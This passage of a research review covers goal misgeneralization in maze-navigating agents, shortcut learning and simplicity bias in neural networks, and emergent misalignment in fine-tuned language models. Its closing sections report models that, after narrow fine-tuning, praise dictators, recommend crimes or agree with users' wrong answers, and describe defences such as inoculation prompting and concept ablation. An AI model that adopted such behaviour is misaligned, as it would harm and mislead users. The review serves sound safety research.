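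Ngo and colleagues set a higher standard, saying that a system plans towards an internally represented goal only if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. They consider it an open question how far policies trained without an explicit model of the world do this. The channels in the mouse's network don't show whether it plans in this way, because an agent that turns towards nearby cheese without predicting anything also needs to represent where the cheese is.

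Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also argue for combining behavioural tests with examining internal representations, partly because an agent that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. Their language-model agent moved through grids presented as text, and its instructions explained that keys open doors. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. This resembles the behaviour of the agent that collected too many keys, but the cause may be different. Arghal and colleagues used an existing model, so its attraction to keys came from its earlier training or from the instructions, not from mazes where keys were scarce.

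### The colour channel and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agents took the gem 89% of the time. They seemed to have learned to go to yellow objects rather than to lines.

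*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a weakness in this result. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this left each object with at most a few coloured pixels. In a sample of levels, the line disappeared completely in about half, and the gem in about 20%. The agents may often have gone to the gem because it was the only object they could see.

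They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with clearly visible objects and no dead ends. Training an agent in it took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

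Most agents trained on the yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, though others chose the gem. If agents simply preferred yellow things to lines, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one.

The likely explanation lies in how the agent receives colours. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green grids and none in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all of these earn the same reward in training. On a black background, an agent that relies on only one channel would detect the following:

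| Objects in the test | Detected through the red channel | Detected through the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| red line and yellow gem | both | gem only |
| green line and yellow gem | gem only | both |
| red line and green line | red line only | green line only |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line over the gem relied on the green channel, while those that chose the gem relied on the red channel. If so, an agent that seems to prefer yellow may simply be unable to see the other object. When both objects are visible in the channel an agent relies on, shape can still influence its choice, as it seems to have done for the agents that chose the green line.

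The red and green lines gave different results at first, probably because the textured backgrounds did not use the three color channels equally. With black backgrounds, the results were much more similar. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line hardly detects red, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across 100 agents, the preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Other influences must account for the rest. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned both a colour and a shape.

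Another result does not fit the explanation, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not account for it. They trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, and expected no such ambiguity. When they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem. A yellow line looks exactly like a red line in the red channel, so an agent that used only that channel should have found the shape it was trained on.

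Within each of these groups, agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Changing the seed was enough to change which object a competent agent pursued, and it sometimes produced very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random moves when both objects were pure red, green or blue lines, and strongly preferred purple ones. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably have missed both.

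### Goals from earlier training

An agent's preferences can also depend on what it learned to pursue earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and many then learned to reach a second. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The goals came in three colours and four shapes, and the tests added one colour and two shapes, making 24 objects. Each agent faced all 276 pairs of these objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

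Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo system for rating chess players, which is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

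The scores revealed several patterns:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.
- Early goals persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds.
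- An early goal could block a later one if the two shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Blocking makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, the agent often valued crosses much less if they came second in training. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no features in common.

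### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that they call *latent policy gradients*. Instead of simulating the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, it simulates ten numbers that stand for what the agent has come to value. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red", a one for "cross" and zeros elsewhere.
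2. Represent the agent by ten hidden numbers, w. A table S, the same for all agents, converts them into values for the features. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, which is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
3. Turn values into choices. In a maze with objects A and B, the agent reaches A first with probability exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
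4. Simulate a stage of training by changing w in small steps that increase p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal object, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. The second term keeps the goal's value from growing forever. If there is no distractor, growth stops when the value reaches 1/τ.
5. Start the next stage with the w that the last one produced.
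6. Choose S, τ and the starting value of w so that the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible across all the agents together.

The fitted τ was 0.698, so a goal's value stops growing at about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching it. Without distractors, the result of a completed stage follows from one formula. Let K(x, g) = φ_x · SSᵀφ_g measure how similar the network treats x and the goal g as being, where x can be an object or a single feature. Training on g then changes the value of x by

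(1/τ − v_g) × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

where v_g is the value of g before the stage begins. The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The rest determines how much of that rise goes to x. A feature gets a large share if the network learns it easily, which appears in the model as a high similarity to itself. The fitted figures are 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black.

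With Brown and Young's fitted similarities, and with all values starting at zero for simplicity, the formula gives these values:

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, because it is red. The second stage needs to raise this by only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and part of the increase goes to red again. The cross shape therefore ends up with a value of 0.36, compared with 0.97 when the agent trains on a red cross alone. The second stage hardly changes the diamond's value. Starting from the fitted values, which are below zero, makes the difference for the cross larger.

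The same pattern occurs in animal learning. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young took inspiration from a standard account of this effect, the Rescorla-Wagner model, in which learning also depends on how much remains to be predicted.

The model was compared with simpler versions by measuring how far predicted choice probabilities were from the observed ones. The measure is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions.

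| Predictor | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| all stages treated as simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so earlier goals matter. Ignoring only the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse, although the difference is larger when the model predicts two-stage training from one-stage agents. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture its effects fully. Even a separate set of feature values fitted to each agent's own choices gives 0.125, so the model comes fairly close to the best result possible from adding up the values of colour and shape.

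Each agent was trained with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results make this a serious limitation for any claim about a single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond, because retraining it with a new seed might give different preferences. The general patterns are more reliable because they average over many combinations of goals, but they still come from one type of network, one training algorithm, and goals made up of just a colour and a shape.

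### Why colour can win in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents went to the yellow gem. The difference may come from the size of the objects in the two mazes. In the yellow-line maze, an object might occupy only one to four pixels, so its shape was often hard to see. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which leaves much more of its shape visible. They also note that earlier studies found a bias towards shape in convolutional networks, the kind of image-processing network they used.

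The colours also differ. Yellow occupies two channels, so replacing a yellow line with a red one removes the signal that some agents relied on. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, so their agents did not have to choose arbitrarily between two channels. The preference for colour in the yellow-line maze may therefore have come largely from a preference for one channel, combined with shapes that were hard to see.

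This account is plausible but untested, because the two groups also used different networks, objects and mazes. One could test it by training Brown and Young's agents on yellow goals, or by shrinking their objects to a few pixels. If the account is right, colour should then matter more.

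## Why networks prefer the easier feature

The size of an object on the screen and the number of colour channels it fills seem to have influenced which goal the maze agents learned, although neither affected the reward. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the correct label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input and use it. In the clean room, the sensor reading and the state of the floor are equally predictive, but the reading is more available because the robot receives it as a single number, whereas it has to infer the state of the floor.

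Most experiments on availability train classifiers, which predict a label from an input. The results apply most directly to reward models and critics, which also learn to predict something from observations. Applying the results to the goal of a whole agent is an extrapolation.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example contains two hidden numbers, and the sign of each number matches the label at a chosen rate. They multiply each number by an amplification factor and spread it over a 100-dimensional input. Amplification adds no information, so it would not affect a statistically optimal classifier. They define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the more available feature minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

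When both features were accurate 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive than the other. Adding layers increased this bias. The bias was small in networks whose units only add and scale their inputs, and much larger in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

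Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average example of a class and the boundary. If one feature has a predictivity of 90% (μ = 1.28) and the other 85% (μ = 1.04), the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

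Making a feature larger in an image has a similar effect to amplifying it. A standard image network trained to classify pictures by the colours of a circle and a square relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was much larger, even if that colour was less predictive than the square's. In photographs of land and water birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognizing birds in the wrong surroundings.

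### What makes a feature simple

Availability describes what a network finds easy, and several measures of simplicity try to predict this in advance:

- *Pieces of the decision boundary.* Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the fewest straight pieces that a boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A sensor reading needs one cut. A feature whose positive and negative examples alternate in five bands needs four.
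- *Frequency.* This is how rapidly something changes across the input. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks often classify textures by a few low-frequency components, although the many high-frequency ones predict better.
- *Sensitivity.* For inputs made of bits, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Copying the first of 20 bits has a sensitivity of 1.
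- *Linear decodability.* This is how well a linear formula can read the feature from the activity of an untrained network. In earlier experiments that Hermann and colleagues cite, networks typically preferred whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode at the start.
- *Description length.* This is the number of bits needed to specify the rule.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, expects these measures to agree closely, except on specially constructed functions. One such exception is parity, which is true when the number of ones among some bits is odd. "Count the ones and check whether the total is odd" is a short rule for any number of bits, but the parity of 20 bits has a sensitivity of 20, the highest possible. Long parities are hard for networks to learn, so a rule that is short in English or code can still be complex for a network.

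### One simple feature against many complex ones

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use simple features. To test its strength, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues created data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One feature needed a single cut to separate the classes, and the other 49 needed four cuts each. They then shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label, and measured how much worse the trained network did.

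Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even to the networks' confidence. This was also true with 249 complex features. The networks could learn complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple feature was absent.

The experimenters also made images by placing a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them classified 95.4% of the photographs correctly when it had only the photographs to use.

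Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is clearly less predictive than a complex one. In another test, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was right 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Most of them got over 99% of the training examples right, so they had probably memorized the exceptions. A reward model could likewise memorize a few training rooms with loose sensors without learning anything about floors.

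Networks prefer the easier feature partly because a simple feature gives training a consistent direction. With a complex feature, one class might lie in the middle of the feature's range and the other on both sides. A small weight on this feature then helps about as many examples as it hurts, whether the weight is positive or negative. As a result, according to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, the gradients for a simple feature's weights steadily increase, while those for a complex feature's weights fluctuate. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues prove for one such dataset that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define the bias more generally and show that networks of this kind have it.

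### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one feature that fits the labels, it has little reason to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. It follows from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let ŷ be the network's output, and let m = yŷ, which is large when the network is confidently right. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the training signal from the example is proportional to

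1 / (1 + e^m)

The signal is 0.5 at the start, when m is about 0. If a reward model learns the sensor reading first and reaches m = 5 in every room, the signal falls to 0.0067. The updates that could teach it about the floor are then 75 times weaker than at the start, and they weaken further as the model grows more confident.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of a network when the two features differ in strength and overlap in the examples. They illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the games in the book, so training does not push it to learn chess.

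Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights, which stops the network from becoming too confident in one feature. They tested it on coloured digits whose labels depended on the digit. The colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% with training on grey digits. The decoupled network still learned the colour but was less confident in it, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

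This success depended on information from outside the training data, because the experimenters used the test data, where the colours were reversed, to choose the strength of the penalty. In the training data, colour predicted the label better than shape did, since the experimenters had flipped a quarter of the labels at random and shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot generally assume access to such test data.

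### When a shortcut helps

If a few training examples contradict the proxy, starvation can help the network learn the intended feature. A network that relies on a shortcut with 90% predictivity minimizes its loss by being 90% confident. Each example that fits the shortcut then produces a signal of 0.1, while each counterexample produces a signal of 0.9.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to determine whether the sum of five integers was odd. The shortcut was to check whether the largest integer was odd. The table gives the share of 30 runs that at some point reached perfect accuracy on test examples where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

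| Training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A misleading shortcut thus helped the larger network learn the correct rule but kept the smaller one from learning it. Chou and Hoang suggest, from correlational evidence, that the larger network quickly learned the shortcut, after which the counterexamples dominated its training and pushed it towards the correct rule. The strength of the signal cannot be the whole explanation, because counterexamples also produced about nine times as much signal in the one-layer network, which never moved beyond the shortcut at 90%. Success could also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached perfect accuracy at 90%, but 15 of them later lost it.

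### A price in bits

How much data does it take for a better feature to replace a simpler one? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone already has N inputs and needs the labels. A sender can first describe a rule p for predicting labels, then use it to encode the labels in as few bits as possible. The expected total is

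L(p) + N × (H + D(p))

L(p) is the length of the rule's description. H is the average number of bits per label that even the best possible prediction would need, and D(p) is the average excess because p is not the best. Since H is the same for every rule, an ideal compressor chooses the rule that minimizes

L(p) + N × D(p)

A rule's total cost is its model cost plus N times its excess data cost, where N is the number of examples. With few examples, the model cost dominates and the simplest rule has the lowest total, while with many, the most predictive rule does.

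Suppose the intended feature always predicts the label but costs 1,000 bits more to describe than a proxy that errs on a share ε of the examples. The best use of the proxy is to predict with confidence 1 − ε. Each label then costs −log₂(1 − ε) bits when the proxy is right and −log₂ ε bits when it is wrong. For ε = 2%, these are 0.029 and 5.64 bits, so the average excess is

0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.141 bits per example

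The intended feature becomes the cheaper choice when N × 0.141 exceeds 1,000, at about 7,070 examples.

| Error rate of the proxy | Excess bits per example | Examples needed for the switch | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 2% | 0.141 | 7,070 | 141 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 87,700 | 88 |
| 0.01% | 0.00147 | 679,000 | 68 |
| 0 | 0 | never | – |

The number of counterexamples needed changes much less than the total number of examples needed. It even falls as counterexamples become rarer, because when the proxy is almost always right, each exception is more surprising and so takes more bits to encode. Designers who can deliberately add loose sensors therefore need far fewer rooms than those who wait for them to occur by chance.

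The formula also gives the prior odds from the clean room a concrete meaning. A rule that takes L bits to describe has a prior probability of 2^(−L), so if the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits than the proxy, the prior odds are 2^1000 to 1 in favour of the proxy. When the two rules coincide exactly, D is zero for both, so the switch never happens.

### Coloured digits and too much data

Real networks don't explicitly compress anything, so Marty and colleagues tested whether they switch features where the formula predicts. The task was to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. To estimate a feature's description length, they trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative. They then added up how much worse each network predicted new labels than the final network did. A feature that a network learns from few examples therefore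 has a short description length.

In one experiment, the shape of the digit always predicted the label, while its colour predicted it 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. The formula predicted an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually around the predicted point.

Another experiment used images from two environments with opposite relations between colour and label, so colour alone was uninformative. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With a large amount, they used the patterns and colours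 instead, a strategy that would fail in an environment with unfamiliar patterns.

There can therefore be both a minimum and a maximum amount of data for which the intended feature is preferred. The clean room example would have a maximum if the inspector's mistakes followed a pattern. Suppose 1% of the entries are wrong, and a rule that predicts the mistakes takes 1,000 more bits to describe than "the floor is clean". Relying on the floor takes an extra 0.081 bits per room to encode the entries, so predicting the inspector gives a shorter total description after about 12,400 rooms.

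Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Less predictive proxies lost their influence sooner, and networks took longer to switch to larger sets of patterns. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the theory covers only rules that use separate sets of features. It can predict when a network will switch only after someone has measured how fast that network learns each feature, and it does not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another.

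### How design changes the bias

Which features are easy to learn depends on the network. Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The label was the parity of half the bits in a string, and the network had to learn which half. Lengthening the string makes the feature less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive.

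The transformers coped better with flipped labels, which the perceptrons often memorized, but they were more sensitive to length. With 80,000 examples, perceptrons reliably learned strings of up to 22 bits. Transformers reached only 20 bits with 240,000 examples, even when training time increased in proportion to the data. Paren also hid one long, perfectly predictive feature among five short ones that were each right 60% of the time. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the perceptrons learn the long feature, but the transformers often did worse with it than with 8,000 examples.

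Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias, but the models it compared differed in more than architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two types of model used different learning rates and regularization. When the data contained only two competing features, both types behaved similarly and learned to use the better feature from 80,000 examples.

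Peters and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. They trained both on strings with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean strings. For most functions, the rule that best predicts labels from noisy strings is simpler than the true rule. The transformers learned this simpler rule, even in a test where the true rule predicted almost as well. They could learn the true rule when the experimenters penalized low sensitivity, but only if the strength of the penalty was within a narrow range.

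Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the bias by replacing ReLU with a learned function defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve the network's performance on validation data. They tried this on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, where either part predicted the label. Networks with ReLU used only the digit, and their accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. One learned function shifted the networks towards the photograph, and another towards the digit.

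The experimenters had to choose the direction using validation images in which only one part was informative. Even with the new function, the networks also came to rely mainly on the digit if training went on long enough. This fits a result in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, where Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove that simplicity bias intensifies late in training for certain datasets. They suggest that features from the middle of training may be more useful in new conditions. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) also gets networks to use the photograph, by constraining how their weights can change.

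### When the easier feature is the right one

Simplicity bias is also part of why networks generalize at all. Paren's networks learned the parity rule for 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, and classified new strings perfectly. Countless other rules fit the same examples, including memorizing them and guessing the rest. For standard image classification, Teney and colleagues found that learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to a smooth variant already in wide use. Learned functions improved accuracy more on tasks with abrupt changes, such as predictions from tables of data.

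The bias therefore helps when the intended feature is the simpler one for the network. In the clean room, this could depend even on the format of the sensor's message. If the sensor sent a single number, the reading would be the easier feature. If it sent a long string of bits whose parity encoded "clean" or "dirty", the robot might learn to judge the floor from the camera first, and starvation would then keep it from learning the code. The rewards would be identical in both cases. Earlier training can also make the intended feature simpler, because a network that already recognizes dirt needs fewer additional bits to learn the intended goal.

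## How prior knowledge and instructions steer language models

*Pretraining* teaches a language model to predict vast amounts of text, which requires some representation of honesty, flattery, careless programming and most other things people write about. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples. A robot that starts from random weights must learn what a clean floor is before it can pursue one. A pretrained model usually already has concepts for both the intended goal and the proxy, so fine-tuning mostly has to select one of them.

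Under Marty and colleagues' compression argument, both rules then have short descriptions, and the prior odds depend on which takes fewer extra bits to specify. Designers can shift those odds without changing the demonstrated answers by adding an instruction to the examples, suppressing a concept inside the network, or training the model on relevant documents beforehand.

### Emergent misalignment

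Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The training data fit both a narrow reading, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user". Because all the examples involved code, none of them ruled out the broad reading.

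This spread from a narrow lesson to general bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, because the code was no longer evidence of bad intent.

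A plausible reason the model sometimes learns the broad reading is that it already has a concept of a harmful speaker. Strengthening that concept everywhere takes one change, while the narrow rule takes the same change plus a condition that limits it to code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a similar argument from Soligo and colleagues (2026), that the broad solution is easier for the optimizer to find.

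Nadaf looked for such a concept in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers under two system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The resulting differences in the model's internal activity pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. Their average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Adding these directions to the original model's activity caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

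Other evidence suggests that a model's prior shapes how it generalizes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its activity on the test questions before fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the training data equally well but produced less broad misalignment, and found no strong example.

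The security-course result may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's own runs, models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat the model as a person with a character, and instead looks at how similar the training data are to what the base model has already learned.

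Superficial features of training examples can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the aligned and misaligned examples differed in length. When the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Inoculation prompting

A direct instruction can provide a reason for writing insecure code, just as a security course can. *Inoculation prompting* adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training examples, fine-tunes the model as usual, and leaves the request out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the idea independently, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*.

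Bayes' rule shows why this might work. Suppose a helpful assistant writes insecure code in 1% of its answers and a malicious one in 99%. Each insecure answer then favours malice by 99 to 1. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the helpful assistant might write it 90% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1. Tan and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for gradient descent: the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

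In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model learned both habits from the unmodified data. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, it later answered ordinary requests in English, often in capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half made it reliably answer in French.

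To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset contained nothing harmful, only unpopular tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt had to describe the trait to be effective. One that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

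The model's prior knowledge seems to connect the prompt to the trait. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, though "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on two clear cases of a proxy. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this relationship. Instructing the model during training to give ambiance reviews higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false correlation. Similar instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

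In the other case, Gemma 2B Instruct learned from conversations about greatest common divisors in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so agreeing with the user always meant agreeing with a correct answer. Most instructions to treat the user as correct reduced later agreement with wrong answers, though they usually also lowered accuracy on the task slightly. The effect depended heavily on wording, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

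Wichers and colleagues suggest testing candidate instructions on the original model and choosing the one that most strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour. Across four comparisons, how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour correlated with how well it inoculated the model against it, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The test fails if the model doesn't follow instructions yet, as with the base version of Qwen 2.

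Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when someone later asked them to. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

### Removing a concept during training

A designer can also stop the network from using the unwanted concept. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call their version *concept ablation fine-tuning*. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, describe it as removing concepts during fine-tuning to suppress unintended generalizations such as gender bias. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of thousands, many of which people can interpret.

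If h is the activity at some layer and d is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, the network continues its computation with

h′ = h − (h · d)d

where h · d measures how strongly the concept is present. The examples stay the same, but relying on d can no longer reduce the training error, so the network has to fit them in some other way.

Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions while training on bad advice, and misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Waiting until after training to remove the reckless-speaker directions eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

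The narrow behaviour also vanished, with the share of answers giving the bad advice the model had been trained to give falling from 90.2% to zero. A designer who wants a safe adviser would not mind this, but the experiment therefore did not separate the narrow reading from the broad one. Nadaf adds that some fall was inevitable because the measure uses the same alignment scores as the test for broad misalignment.

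Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, separated the two readings better with a penalty on selected features. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and data that taught it to give incorrect financial advice:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model normally, so that it becomes broadly misaligned.
2. Find the features whose activity changed most between the original and the copy.
3. Keep those that cause misalignment when strengthened in the original and reduce it when reversed in the copy. This left 20 features.
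4. Fine-tune the original model again, with a penalty whenever one of these features moves further in the harmful direction than it did before training.

Ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with hardly any incoherent answers. A much stronger penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other subjects, such as health and law. At one setting, the penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and the narrow behaviour fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This was a better trade-off than inoculation prompting in the same comparison.

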